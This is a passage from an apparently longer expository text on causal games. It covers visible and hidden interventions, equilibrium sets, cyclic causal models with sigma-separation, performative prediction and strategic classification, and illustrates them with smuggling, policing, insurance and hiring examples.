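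A multi-agent influence diagram is a causal game if its arrows represent causes, meaning that whatever policies the agents adopt, the resulting Bayesian network correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

### The rules behind the variables

Hammond and colleagues then add a mechanism node for every variable. For a chance or utility node, the mechanism node stands for its conditional distribution, and for a decision node it stands for the agent's policy. Every mechanism node has an arrow into its own variable. Other arrows lead into the policies, from whichever mechanisms the agents take into account. For the two routes, the graph looks like this:

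```
 [detection rates] ===A===> [adversary's policy] <------- [payoff rule]
         |                           |                          |
         v                           v                          |
     captured <------------------- route                        |
         |                           |                          |
         +----> adversary's payoff <-+                          |
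                        ^                                       |
                        +---------------------------------------+
```

The adversary switches to route 2 because of arrow A. To represent a visible intervention, the analyst changes the mechanism node for detection rates, which affects the policy through arrow A and, in turn, the route. To represent a hidden intervention, the analyst directly changes the distribution of "captured" after the adversary has settled on its policy, so the change affects only the variables downstream of capture.

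Standard causal models assume that mechanisms do not depend on one another, and the passive port calculation relied on this invariance. Arrow A is an explicit exception. Dawid had already drawn mechanism nodes in his "extended influence diagrams", but Hammond and colleagues point out that he did not investigate how the mechanisms depend on each other.

The analyst still has to specify how an agent responds to the mechanisms it knows about. A rationality relation lists the policies the agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanism nodes, usually its best responses. The list can contain several policies, since the agent may be indifferent between them. If each agent makes only one decision, the combinations of policies that satisfy all the best-response relations are exactly the Nash equilibria. The graph may contain loops between policies, such as the one for the patrol and the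 smuggler.

### Testing whether a mechanism matters

An analyst can often tell from the graph alone that a mechanism is irrelevant to a policy. Hammond and colleagues' test starts from a graph in which every mechanism node has just one arrow, into its own variable. Take an agent with decision D, and let M be the mechanism in question. M can matter to the agent's best response if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

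- A path is open from M to one of the agent's payoffs downstream of D, given D and everything the agent observes before choosing.
- A path is open from M to something the agent observes before choosing, given nothing.

A path is "open" if d-separation does not block it. If both conditions fail, M is irrelevant whatever the numbers are. If either holds, M matters for some numbers, though perhaps not the actual ones.

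In the two-route example, the adversary observes nothing before it chooses. Given the route, the path from the detection rates through capture to the adversary's payoff is open, so arrow A belongs in the graph. If we add a payoff for the defender that depends on whether the police catch the adversary, the only path from the rule for that payoff to the adversary's payoff is blocked, because it runs through the defender's payoff, where two arrows meet. An adversary who knows the detection rates therefore doesn't need to know what the defender wants.

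The second condition covers policies for situations that never arise. Suppose Bob's tree never falls sick without poison. If Alice never poisons it, Bob's plan for a sick tree has no consequences, so any plan is a best response. If she sometimes poisons it, a bad plan lowers his expected utility. Alice's policy therefore affects Bob's set of best responses, even though he can act well without knowing it. Koller and Milch's older test has only the first condition, which is enough if one requires sensible plans for every situation.

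Likewise, in the harbour example, a smuggler who can see whether the inspectors are there before choosing a harbour can act well without knowing how often they come.

### Changing the game before or after solving it

Hammond and colleagues call visible interventions pre-policy and hidden ones post-policy. For a visible intervention, the analyst changes the game and then solves it. For a hidden one, the analyst solves the original game and then changes it. With other detection rates on route 1, and 20% on route 2 throughout, the two procedures give these results:

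| Detection rate on route 1 | Value of route 1 to the adversary | Chance of capture, hidden change | Chance of capture, visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (idle system) | 7.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 4.8 | 0.52 | anything from 0.20 to 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A rise to 50% is too small to change the adversary's mind, so it doesn't matter whether the adversary knows. At 52% the two routes are equally good, and the chance of capture depends on how the adversary breaks the tie.

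Hidden and visible interventions differ in whether agents know about them, regardless of when they happen. Checks that the police secretly installed last year are hidden, while checks announced for next month are visible. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives the example of a supply chain, where the effect of a disruption at one firm depends on how the other firms adapt and whether each one knows about it.

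Because a game may not determine a unique forecast, as Smithline argued, Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one answer for each equilibrium. They illustrate this with Michael Spence's job-market game. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker went, then decides whether to offer a job. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

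The equilibria that they list are of three kinds:

- No worker goes to university, and the firm hires them anyway. The worker's expected payoff is 5.
- Lazy workers stay away and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others. The worker's expected payoff is 4.
- All workers go, because the firm hires every graduate and at most 60% of the others. The worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

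Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. In the second and third kinds of equilibrium, the firm hires all graduates, so the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the first kind, the firm expects no graduates and could offer one a job with any probability from 0 to 1, so the worker's expected payoff could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

A visible intervention can narrow the range of the worker's expected utility across equilibria. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows it, the firm can't infer a worker's temperament from a degree. Its best policy is to hire everyone, so the worker's expected utility is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 in every equilibrium. If the firm didn't know about the lottery, the worker's expected utility could be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25.

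Given a set of answers, the analyst can report the lowest and highest values or check whether a statement holds in every equilibrium. Settable systems, another framework for causal models with feedback, avoid multiple answers by specifying the procedure that selects one equilibrium.

### When only some agents know

Hammond and colleagues' definitions cover interventions that every agent can see and interventions that none can. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend them to interventions that only some agents can see. They start with four primitive operations: changing the distribution of a variable, changing a mechanism node, adding a variable and removing a variable. Their first theorem states that each of these is a valid intervention and that every intervention is some combination of them. The second part holds because one can turn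 any game into any other by adding all the new variables, removing all the old ones and then attaching the new rationality relations.

The second theorem concerns which interventions each agent knows about. For any set of interventions, whichever part of it each agent sees, there is a sequence of batches of primitive operations that produces every agent's view of the game exactly, each at some point in the sequence. The proof builds this sequence by applying the interventions the first agent sees, reversing them, applying those the second agent sees, and so on.

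The theorem leads to an algorithm for predicting the outcome:

1. Apply the next batch of changes.
2. Solve the game as it now stands.
3. Fix the policies of the agents who see this version of the game.
4. Repeat until no batches remain, and then calculate the result.

The paper's pseudocode fixes the policies before it applies each batch, but the theorem and worked examples require the order given here.

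For example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, must each cooperate with the other or defect. If both cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve two. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves five. Each prisoner is always better off defecting, so both defect, and they serve four years in total. Now the authorities falsely tell Alice that both will go free if both cooperate, and she assumes that Bob has heard the same. In the game she believes they are playing, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Suppose she is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The authorities then withdraw the promise, and Bob, who never heard it, defects. The total sentence is equally likely to be five years or four, so the promise has raised the expected total from four years to 4.5.

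This result depends on what Alice believes about Bob. If she knew that he hadn't heard the promise, she would expect him to defect and would defect too. An analyst therefore has to choose the order of the batches carefully, because it determines what each agent assumes about the others' knowledge as well as which interventions the agent sees.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is intractable in general, as is most exact inference in Bayesian networks. It is practical only when the graph is suitably sparse and there are few agents and actions. It also picks one equilibrium at random each time it solves the game, so a single run gives only one of the possible answers. Finally, it requires an equilibrium to exist, and Hammond and colleagues show that there may be none if an agent makes several decisions, forgets what it knew earlier and has to randomise separately at each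 one.

### Side effects on incentives

An intervention on an ordinary variable can also change which mechanisms an agent's best policy depends on. In the job-market game, the firm's best policy depends on the worker's policy, because what a degree reveals about temperament depends on who chooses to get one. If the government sends everyone to university and the firm knows it, this dependence disappears. Mishra and colleagues derive this from the graph, where the intervention removes the arrows into the university decision and so removes every open path from the worker's policy to anything that matters to the firm.

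Hiding degrees from the firm, even if meant only to keep personal records private, would likewise remove the worker's reason to go to university. With the payoffs above, no worker would go and the firm would hire everyone.

Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring how robust a dependence is by the smallest number of variables one must intervene on to remove it for every choice of numbers. They call an intervention incentive-invariant if it leaves all such dependences unchanged. A defender could use this to check whether a change such as a new reporting rule would give an adversary a reason to watch something it previously ignored.

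### Commitment as an intervention

A visible intervention on an agent's own policy is a commitment. Mishra and colleagues use a game between a leader, who plays T or B, and a follower, who plays L or R. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at once, T is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects T and plays L, so the leader gets 2. If the leader first commits to B and the follower knows it, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3. The analyst represents this commitment in the graph by fixing the leader's policy node at B, which affects the follower's policy through the arrow from one to the other.

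The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture:

| Leader's commitment | Follower plays | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 2 | 1 |
| B | R | 3 | 2 |
| T half the time | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| T two thirds of the time | R, if the follower breaks a tie in the leader's favour | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| B, but the follower doesn't know | L | 1 | 0 |

Mishra and colleagues note that committing to B makes both sides better off. The leader's best commitment, however, leaves the follower worse off than no commitment would. In the last row, they give the leader's payoff as 2, but by their own table a leader who plays B against L gets 1, so a secret commitment is worse for the leader than none.

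The police on the two routes can use commitment too. If they want captures and can't keep their detection rates secret, they do better by announcing a rate of 51% on route 1 than 60%. At 60%, the adversary switches to route 2, where the police catch it 20% of the time. At 51%, route 1 is worth 4.9 to the adversary, slightly more than route 2, so it stays and the police catch it 51% of the time.

### What would have happened otherwise

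Answering a counterfactual question takes more than probabilities. Suppose an agent got through on route 1 when the detection rate was 30%. Would the police have caught it at 60%? One way to model this is to give the agent a luck score, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and assume the police catch it if the score is below the detection rate. The agent got through, so its score was at least 0.3. If the higher rate had been hidden from the agent, its chance of capture would have been 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If the rate had been visible, the agent would have taken route 2, where the detection rate is 20%. It would certainly have got through there if its luck score had stayed the same, but would have faced a 20% chance of capture if luck is independent on each route. Which of these assumptions is right cannot be determined from capture rates alone.

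Games add a further difficulty, because what happened is evidence about which equilibrium the agents were playing. For the imagined world, Hammond and colleagues mostly solve the changed game from scratch and ignore the old equilibrium. This is simpler, although it can throw away relevant information. They also describe the alternative of keeping every policy that the intervention could not have affected.

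### A ban on charging loyal customers more

Hammond and colleagues' most realistic example is the British home insurance market. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged them more at renewal. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The insurers would know about the ban when they set their prices, so it is a visible intervention on their pricing policies.

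The model has two insurers and one customer, and most of its figures come from market data for 2013 to 2018. A policy costs the insurer £206 and is worth £296 to the customer. Switching insurer costs a savvy customer £38, and the other 28% never switch. Hammond and colleagues assume that the first insurer starts with 60% of customers. They find that before the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244, the most they can charge before savvy customers leave. After the ban, the first insurer charges everyone £288 and the second charges £250.

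The regulator expected less switching, higher prices for those who switch, lower prices for those who renew and a gain for customers overall. The first two predictions hold in the model, but the other two do not. The customer's average benefit falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removed the cost of switching, everyone would pay £224 and the average benefit would rise to £72.

However, these prices do not seem to be best responses, because at least one insurer could gain by changing its price. At £288 and £250, a savvy customer of the first insurer is indifferent between staying and switching. If such customers stay, the second insurer could win them all by charging £249, which would raise its expected profit from £17.60 to about £35.80. If they switch, the first insurer could keep them by charging £287, which would raise its expected profit from about £13.80 to £48.60. The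 example shows how to set up a policy question as a causal game, but its figures are weak evidence about the ban. Hammond and colleagues call the model highly simplified.

### How much depends on the payoffs and on rationality

To solve a causal game, the analyst needs to know what the agents want. In the two-route example, the prediction for a visible rise to 60% depends on the adversary valuing entry by route 2 at more than 5. If that value were 4 instead of 6, the expected value of route 2 would be only 3.2, the adversary would stay on route 1, and the chance of capture would be 0.6 instead of 0.2.

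Vonk and colleagues reply that causal games also reduce the work of gathering judgements, because nobody has to supply probabilities for the decision nodes. They point to established methods of questioning experts about the payoffs. Those methods suit a company modelling its own choices better than a police force modelling a smuggler's. Hammond and colleagues further assume that all the agents know the game's true probabilities and payoffs. They say one could relax this assumption, but doing so would add complications that they leave aside. Adversarial risk analysis allows for uncertainty about the adversary's payoffs from the start, and analysts can sometimes infer those payoffs from data on past choices.

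Some questions can be answered without payoffs, as with the relevance test, which uses only the graph. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, take a logical approach and turn a causal model into a game without payoffs. They can then check whether a group of agents had a strategy that would have prevented an outcome, given how the others behaved. This helps assign responsibility for a past outcome, but it doesn't predict which strategy an adversary will choose.

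Multiple equilibria are a harder problem. In the job-market game, for example, the range from −1.5 to 3.5 is too wide to guide a decision. Hammond and colleagues reply that the range is wide because the assumptions don't imply a single answer, and that analysts can narrow it with a stricter definition of equilibrium. One such definition, trembling-hand perfection, requires policies to remain sensible when other agents occasionally make mistakes.

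That reply makes the choice of rationality relation more important. In a game with two agents, trembling-hand perfection rules out any policy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Cooperating is such a policy for Alice, even if she believes the false promise. If Bob cooperates, she goes free whatever she does, and if he defects, she serves five years if she cooperates and two if she defects. The promise therefore has no effect under the stricter definition, because she still defects and the total stays at four years.

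Hammond and colleagues point out that rationality relations can also describe agents who settle for a nearly optimal policy. Suppose the adversary on the two routes accepts any payoff within 1 of the best available. After a visible rise to 60%, route 1 is worth 4 and route 2 is worth 4.8, so the adversary might take either, and the chance of capture could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. To narrow this forecast, the defender needs evidence of how this adversary has responded to similar differences in payoff before.

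## What happens when both sides adapt, or when many people adapt at once?

In most of the examples so far, the defender acts once and the adversary reacts. Police forces also react to smugglers, for instance by sending more boats to a coast where smuggling is rising, and the smugglers then react to the boats. Two equations are enough to model this loop. Let S be the monthly amount of smuggling on a coast and P the amount of patrolling, with invented numbers:

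S = 100 − 0.8P + u_S

P = 20 + 0.5S + u_P

Each extra unit of patrol reduces smuggling by 0.8 units, and each extra unit of smuggling adds 0.5 units of patrol. The terms u_S and u_P are random shocks, such as storms or staff illness, that average zero. Without shocks, the only values that satisfy both equations are S = 60 and P = 50. The graph has arrows in both directions between S and P, so it is cyclic.

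### Two ways to add a patrol

Suppose the government fixes patrols at 51, whatever the smugglers do. This replaces the second equation with P = 51, as Pearl's do-operator does. The first equation then gives S = 59.2, so smuggling falls by 0.8.

Now suppose the government pays for one more patrol but lets the police keep their rule for responding to smuggling. The second equation becomes P = 21 + 0.5S. Substituting it into the first gives

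S = 100 − 0.8 × (21 + 0.5S) = 83.2 − 0.4S,

so S = 83.2 / 1.4 = 59.43, and smuggling falls by only about 0.57. As smuggling falls, the police withdraw some boats, and patrols end up 0.71 units higher instead of a full unit.

The same algebra works for any number of variables. Let V be the list of variables, B the matrix of their direct effects on one another, X an input that the policymaker controls, Γ its direct effects, and U the shocks. Then V = BV + ΓX + U, which rearranges to V = (I − B)⁻¹(ΓX + U), where I is the identity matrix. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, give the total effect of X on an outcome Y as

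effect = e_Yᵀ (I − B)⁻¹ Γ,

where e_Yᵀ picks out the row for Y. For the coast, with S first and P second, the matrices are

```
B = |  0    -0.8 |      (I - B)^-1 = (1/1.4) x |  1    -0.8 |
    |  0.5   0   |                             |  0.5   1   |
```

An extra patrol enters through the second equation, so its effect on smuggling is the top right entry, −0.8 / 1.4.

An analyst who deleted the arrow from smuggling to patrols to make the graph acyclic would predict a fall of 0.8 under both policies. Deleting a loop can also hide a dependence. Dadgostari and Nazemi describe two competitors who each cut output by half a unit for every unit the other produces. A graph that omits this rivalry implies that their outputs are independent given each competitor's own circumstances. With independent shocks of equal size, the correlation given those circumstances is −0.8.

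### Loops with no solution, or several

The formula gives the point where both equations hold, but the two sides may not reach it. If the police added two patrols for each unit of smuggling, the equations would still have one solution, and an extra patrol would cut smuggling by 0.8 / 2.6 = 0.31. But if the two sides took turns responding in full, each correction would be 1.6 times as large as the one before, and they would move further and further from the solution. In a two-variable loop, taking turns leads to the solution only if the product of the two effects lies between −1 and 1.

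Other loops have no solution at all. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, call a group of equations uniquely solvable if it has exactly one solution for almost every value of the shocks, whatever values the variables outside the group take. Acyclic models always meet this condition. Cyclic models may not, and an intervention can take a solution away. One of their examples has three equations:

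x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

One could read x₁ and x₂ as the spending of two rivals who match each other, and x₃ as a restraint on the second rival that strengthens as the first spends more. While x₃ responds to x₁, x₂ settles at e₂ + e₃. Fixing x₃ at 1 means the first two equations can both hold only if e₁ + e₂ = −1, which almost never happens, so the intervention has no predicted outcome. This happens because x₁ and x₂ are not uniquely solvable on their own, even before the intervention. If every subset of the variables is uniquely solvable, any intervention that fixes variables leaves a model with exactly one solution.

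### Why d-separation can fail

Loops can also invalidate d-separation, the rule for reading independence from a graph. Suppose that S and P now measure departures from normal levels, and that each side reacts to the other only in some months:

S = A × P + u_S

P = C × S + u_P

A is −1 in months when the smugglers have lookouts and 0 otherwise. C is 1 in months when the police have an analyst on duty and 0 otherwise. Two separate coin tosses decide A and C, and the shocks are normally distributed. The graph is A → S ⇄ P ← C. According to d-separation, A and C are independent given S and P, because conditioning on S and P blocks both paths between them.

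In months when smuggling and patrols are both exactly normal (S = P = 0), both shocks must be zero, whatever A and C are. But when both sides react, the feedback pulls S and P towards normal, which makes this outcome twice as likely as under any of the other three combinations of A and C. (The likelihood contains the factor |1 − A × C|, which is 2 when A = −1 and C = 1, and 1 otherwise.) In these months, the chance that the analyst is on duty is therefore 2/3 if the smugglers have lookouts and 1/2 if they don't. So A and C are dependent given S and P, although d-separation implies that they are independent.

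Forré and Mooij introduced a more cautious rule, σ-separation, in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2017). It puts two variables in the same feedback group if each can reach the other along the arrows. It treats points where two arrows meet as d-separation does, but conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path only if that variable has an arrow on the path leading out of its feedback group. On the path A → S → P ← C, the arrow out of S leads to P, which is in the same group, so conditioning on S no longer blocks the path. The new rule therefore does not imply that A and C are independent.

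Forré and Mooij proved that σ-separated variables are independent if each feedback group is uniquely solvable, as Bongers and colleagues report. σ-separation and the older rule agree on acyclic graphs. The older rule also remains valid for two kinds of cyclic model that meet this condition: linear models whose shocks have a probability density, and models in which all the modelled variables are discrete. It is therefore safe for the two-equation model at the start of this section, but not for the version with lookouts, where S depends on the product of A and P. Forré and Mooij also extended the do-calculus to cyclic models in 2019.

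*Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) drops the requirement that a model have a unique solution. It gives a graph separation rule for every consistent cyclic model whose variables each have finitely many values, which covers many games with several equilibria. A continuous variable, such as tonnes of smuggled goods, would first have to be divided into a finite number of bands.

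### Settings and responses

Pearl's definition of a causal model requires a unique solution for every set of background conditions. The economists White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, object that this rules out many games. They give each variable two roles. Its response is the value that its own equation produces, and its setting is a value that somebody assigns to it. Responses go on the left of the equations and settings on the right:

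S (response) = 100 − 0.8 × P (setting)

P (response) = 20 + 0.5 × S (setting)

Neither equation contains a loop. A loop appears only if the analyst overlays the two graphs, and White and Chalak regard it as an artefact of the overlay. The analyst also states which variables are free to respond together, which White and Chalak call choosing a partition. If smuggling and patrols respond jointly, their responses are 60 and 50. Entering those values as settings in the separate equations gives the same values, so the two descriptions agree.

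The partition explains why an extra patrol had two different effects. The effect is 0.8 when patrols are a setting and only smuggling is free to respond, and 0.57 when both are free to respond to a change in funding.

Each side can have a best reply to any fixed choice by the other even when no pair of fixed choices is stable. This happens in the earlier contest between one patrol and a smuggler with two harbours. It also happens in matching pennies, which White and Chalak discuss, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If players can randomise, a finite game always has at least one equilibrium, but it may have several. When there are several, White and Chalak add a selection rule, such as a convention that everybody follows, to the fixed attributes of the system. The model then gives a single answer, but the analyst needs to know the rule.

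### Interventions on a whole game

Dadgostari and Nazemi build a cyclic causal model directly from a game. An equilibrium causal game lists the players, their actions, payoffs and information, the type of equilibrium, and the rule for selecting one. The equilibrium conditions become the model's equations. An analyst can intervene on four kinds of object and then solve the game again:

| What changes | Example on the coast |
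|---|---|
| A mechanism | The government holds patrols at 51 |
| A payoff | A court doubles the fine for smuggling |
| The set of players | The police break up one gang |
| The selection of an equilibrium | A launch date for boat licences leads skippers who would comply only if others did to start together |

The framework suits visible interventions better than hidden ones because the players settle into a new equilibrium after every change. An intervention has a well-defined result if each feedback group in the edited game is uniquely solvable. The result can also be well defined when the game has several equilibria, if the selection rule picks a single equilibrium with no others arbitrarily close to it. Even then, data may not be enough to predict the result. Dadgostari and Nazemi's theorem on predicting interventions from an identified linear model excludes adding players and, when there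 are several equilibria, changing the selection.

Their separation criterion is σ-separation applied to the graph of the game. It guarantees independence if the graph shows every common cause of the shocks and every strongly connected subset of the variables is uniquely solvable. A subset is strongly connected if each variable in it can reach every other along arrows that stay inside the subset. The criterion can miss independences. On the graph A → S ⇄ P ← C, it never implies that A and C are independent given S and P, and in the example with lookouts they were dependent. But A and C are independent given S and P in every uniquely solvable model with this graph whose variables have finitely many values, provided that the sources of randomness on A's side are independent of those on C's.

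Dadgostari and Nazemi also report a simulation with 300 linear models, about half of them cyclic, in which ordinary d-separation implied false independences on 27.3% of the graphs and σ-separation implied none. The 27.3% figure is hard to reconcile with Forré and Mooij's theorem, under which d-separation is valid for linear models of this kind. The simulation may have applied d-separation to graphs without their loops, so the figure is weak evidence against d-separation.

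Unlike a general cyclic model, the game also lets the analyst test the players' motives. In a potential game, a single function tracks every player's incentive to change course, as it does for drivers who all want to avoid the same traffic. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that in a linear potential game, any two players who react to each other must affect each other with the same sign, so the product of their two effects is positive. On the coast the product is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. Patrols and smuggling therefore can't form a potential game, and the analyst can't use the extra restrictions that such games place on B.

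### What passive data hide and experiments recover

Suppose first that the police can measure smuggling and patrols directly, and that the two shocks are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A regression of smuggling on patrols would then show smuggling falling by only 0.24 units per unit of patrol. A rival model in which patrols do not depend on smuggling, and each unit of patrol prevents only 0.24 units of smuggling, fits the records equally well. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that effects inside a loop are generally unidentified when the shocks are normal, no variable outside the loop affects the loop, and the analyst's only restriction on B is that no variable directly affects itself. Shocks with other distributions can remove this ambiguity.

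A second difficulty arises when the police see only indirect signs of smuggling, such as street prices and tips from informants. Dadgostari and Nazemi write the observed signs as HV, where H is an unknown matrix of sensors. They consider linear systems of at least two variables in which no variable directly affects itself, feedback dies out, and the analyst doesn't know which variables affect which. They also assume that an analyst who knew H could reconstruct V from the signs. Under these conditions, the analyst can learn nothing about B from passive data.

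This is because the data depend on H and B only through the product M = H(I − B)⁻¹. For any other stable matrix B′, setting H′ = M(I − B′) gives the same product. Suppose two signs on the coast track smuggling and patrols exactly. The data would be the same if neither side reacted to the other and the first sign instead measured 0.71 × smuggling − 0.57 × patrols, and the second 0.36 × smuggling + 0.71 × patrols. This holds whatever the shape of the shocks' distribution.

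Extra funding for patrols doesn't solve the sensor problem, because it leaves B as it was and so reveals only M again. An intervention on the mechanism can solve it. The police might choose patrol levels by lottery for a few months, which cuts the arrow from smuggling to patrols. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that comparing the system's responses with and without that arrow recovers the row of (I − B)⁻¹ that belongs to patrols. If a is the effect of patrols on smuggling and b is the effect of smuggling on patrols, the two entries in this row are

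b / (1 − ab) = 0.357 and 1 / (1 − ab) = 0.714.

Dividing the first by the second gives b = 0.5, and the second then gives a = −0.8, so we can work out how both sides react from one intervention on the police.

With d variables, d − 1 such interventions are enough if the one untargeted variable directly affects all the others. Otherwise, d are necessary. For example, if three gangs form a ring in which each reacts only to the next, the analyst must target all three. These counts assume that the analyst doesn't know which variables affect which. If the analyst already knew that the gangs formed a ring, one target would be enough.

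The theorem also requires responses to probes of known size, applied to every variable before and during each targeted intervention. Its counts don't include these probes. The sensors must stay the same throughout, the probes must not affect them directly, and the system must still have a solution after each intervention. On the coast, the police would have to push smuggling itself up or down by a known amount, which is harder with a hidden opponent than the equivalent is for an engineer with a power grid.

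The lottery could also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Smugglers who learn that patrols are random may start to respond to the odds of a patrol instead of the latest patrol level. The figure of −0.8 would then describe only their old habits, which is Lucas's objection again.

The numerical evidence comes from simulations. In a network of eight agents whose states were visible, the method's relative error in predicting the effect of removing an agent fell from 0.22 with eight experimental conditions to 0.04 with 32. These agents responded linearly, as the method assumes. When Dadgostari and Nazemi made the responses increasingly curved in another simulation, the average error rose from 0.05 to 0.35. That average covers only the 14 of 20 runs that settled into an equilibrium at every level of curvature.

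### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A large population of small reactors is simpler in one respect. No single taxpayer can influence a tax office's forecast of evasion, so the office can treat the population's response as a fixed function of the forecast. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcomes it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be the published prediction and D(θ) the distribution of outcomes that follows. They define two kinds of solution:

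- A prediction θ_S is stable if no other prediction would have a lower average error on outcomes from D(θ_S).
- A prediction θ_O is optimal if it has the lowest average error when each prediction θ faces its own outcomes, D(θ).

Suppose people evade tax more readily when they think that others do, so that a forecast θ leads a share 0.2 + 0.6θ of them to evade. The office scores its forecast by the squared error for each person, with 1 for evading and 0 for paying:

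| Forecast | Share who evade | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (stable) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

An office that begins with a forecast of 0 sees 20% evade. If it updates its forecast to 0.2, it sees 32% evade, and further updates bring the forecast to 0.5, where it matches the outcome. Yet 0.5 is the least accurate forecast here, and 0 and 1 are the most accurate. Four times as many people evade under a forecast of 1 as under a forecast of 0, so accuracy is a poor goal for an office that wants people to pay.

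Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating leads to a single stable point if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the population's reaction is weak enough. With squared error, weak enough means that a unit change in the forecast moves the average outcome by less than one unit. They also prove that the weaker the reaction, the closer stable and optimal points must be. To find the optimum, the office needs to know how D(θ) changes with θ, which it can't learn from data gathered under a single forecast.

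### Gaming a rule or meeting its purpose

People can react more precisely when an institution publishes the rule it uses to judge each of them. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which the institution chooses a classifier and people then change their features in response. A person with features x makes the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the classifier's score minus the cost of the change. In experiments on real data, classifiers that allowed for this behaviour were more accurate than standard ones, even with only a little gaming. According to the paper, institutions often cite gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret, especially in credit scoring.

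Not every reaction defeats the rule's purpose. If a customs office inspects firms whose paperwork contains errors, some may tidy their paperwork and others may stop smuggling. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate these cases by treating each person's reaction as an intervention in a causal model. If Y is the quality that the institution cares about, they define

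improvement = average Y after people react − average Y before.

A rule encourages improvement if the changes people make in response raise the quality it is meant to select for, and gaming if they don't. One example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule can raise skill. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise applicants' scores but not their skill. The company's records may look the same in both cases.

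Miller and colleagues show that a rule can raise Y even when it uses a feature that is not a cause of Y. Suppose that study raises skill (Y), skill raises a test score, and the company looks only at the score. Applicants can also raise the score directly, by learning tricks. If changing study by a and the score by b takes ½(a² + b²) of effort, applicants raise the score by 1 and don't study. If it takes ½(a² − ab + 1.25b²), so that studying makes the score easier to raise, they raise study by 0.5 and the score by 1. Skill then rises by 0.5, although the score is not a cause of skill.

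The main theorem concerns a procedure that always finds a rule that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose the analyst knows which variables are directly connected but not which way the arrows point. To test a connection between X and W, the analyst sets W as the quality to improve and makes every change except a change to X prohibitively difficult. If the procedure finds a rule that works, the arrow runs from X to W. If it reports that none exists, the arrow runs from W to X. Using the procedure once per connection therefore gives the direction of every arrow, which can't always be determined from observational data.

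The theorem requires the variables to be bounded, and for every arrow, some change to the cause must raise the average of the effect. The second condition fails if, for example, W equals X multiplied by a random number that averages zero. The theorem also requires the procedure to succeed on every problem, so a company could find one good hiring rule by luck, without working out the causal graph. Miller and colleagues add that their results don't rule out designing good incentives, but mean that success without causal understanding is unlikely.

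People's reactions can also supply that understanding. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes methods that treat changes in a published rule as instruments, meaning outside influences that affect the outcome only by changing behaviour. Suppose the company gives more weight to open-source work, and applicants then make two more contributions each and score 0.6 points higher on a separate measure of skill. Each contribution appears to add 0.3 points, but this estimate is valid only if the new rule affects skill through contributions alone and doesn't attract a different group of applicants. These methods apply to regression, where the rule gives a numerical score. The paper itself studies yes-or-no decisions and mainly focuses on keeping them accurate once people have reacted.

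## What can data gathered before an intervention reveal about the reaction to it?

In the example of the two routes into a country, the forecast for visible checks depended on how much the adversary valued entry by route 2. The police don't know that value, and they may not be able to work it out even from years of complete records showing who used which route and how many people they caught.

### Two models that fit the same records

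The detection rates are still 30% on route 1 and 20% on route 2. Nobody in the records uses route 2, so the police must know its rate from another source, such as tests with their own staff. The adversary's values of 10 for entry by route 1 and 0 for capture only set the utility scale. The only unknown is the adversary's value for entry by route 2, which is 4 in model A and 6 in model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
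|---|---|---|
| Expected value of route 1, idle system | 7 | 7 |
| Expected value of route 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Route used, idle system | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of capture, idle system | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected value of route 1 after a visible rise in detection to 60% | 4 | 4 |
| Route used after the rise | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of capture after the rise | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Models A and B produce exactly the same idle data but imply different effects of the visible rise, so the police cannot identify that effect from idle data, however many records they have.

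In the proof, the police can assume that the adversary maximises expected utility, knows the detection rates, and has only two options. Dropping any of these assumptions would admit more models and make the problem worse. The effect of a hidden rise, however, is identifiable here. The adversary stays on route 1 in both models, and the chance of capture is 0.60.

### Variation that the adversary could see

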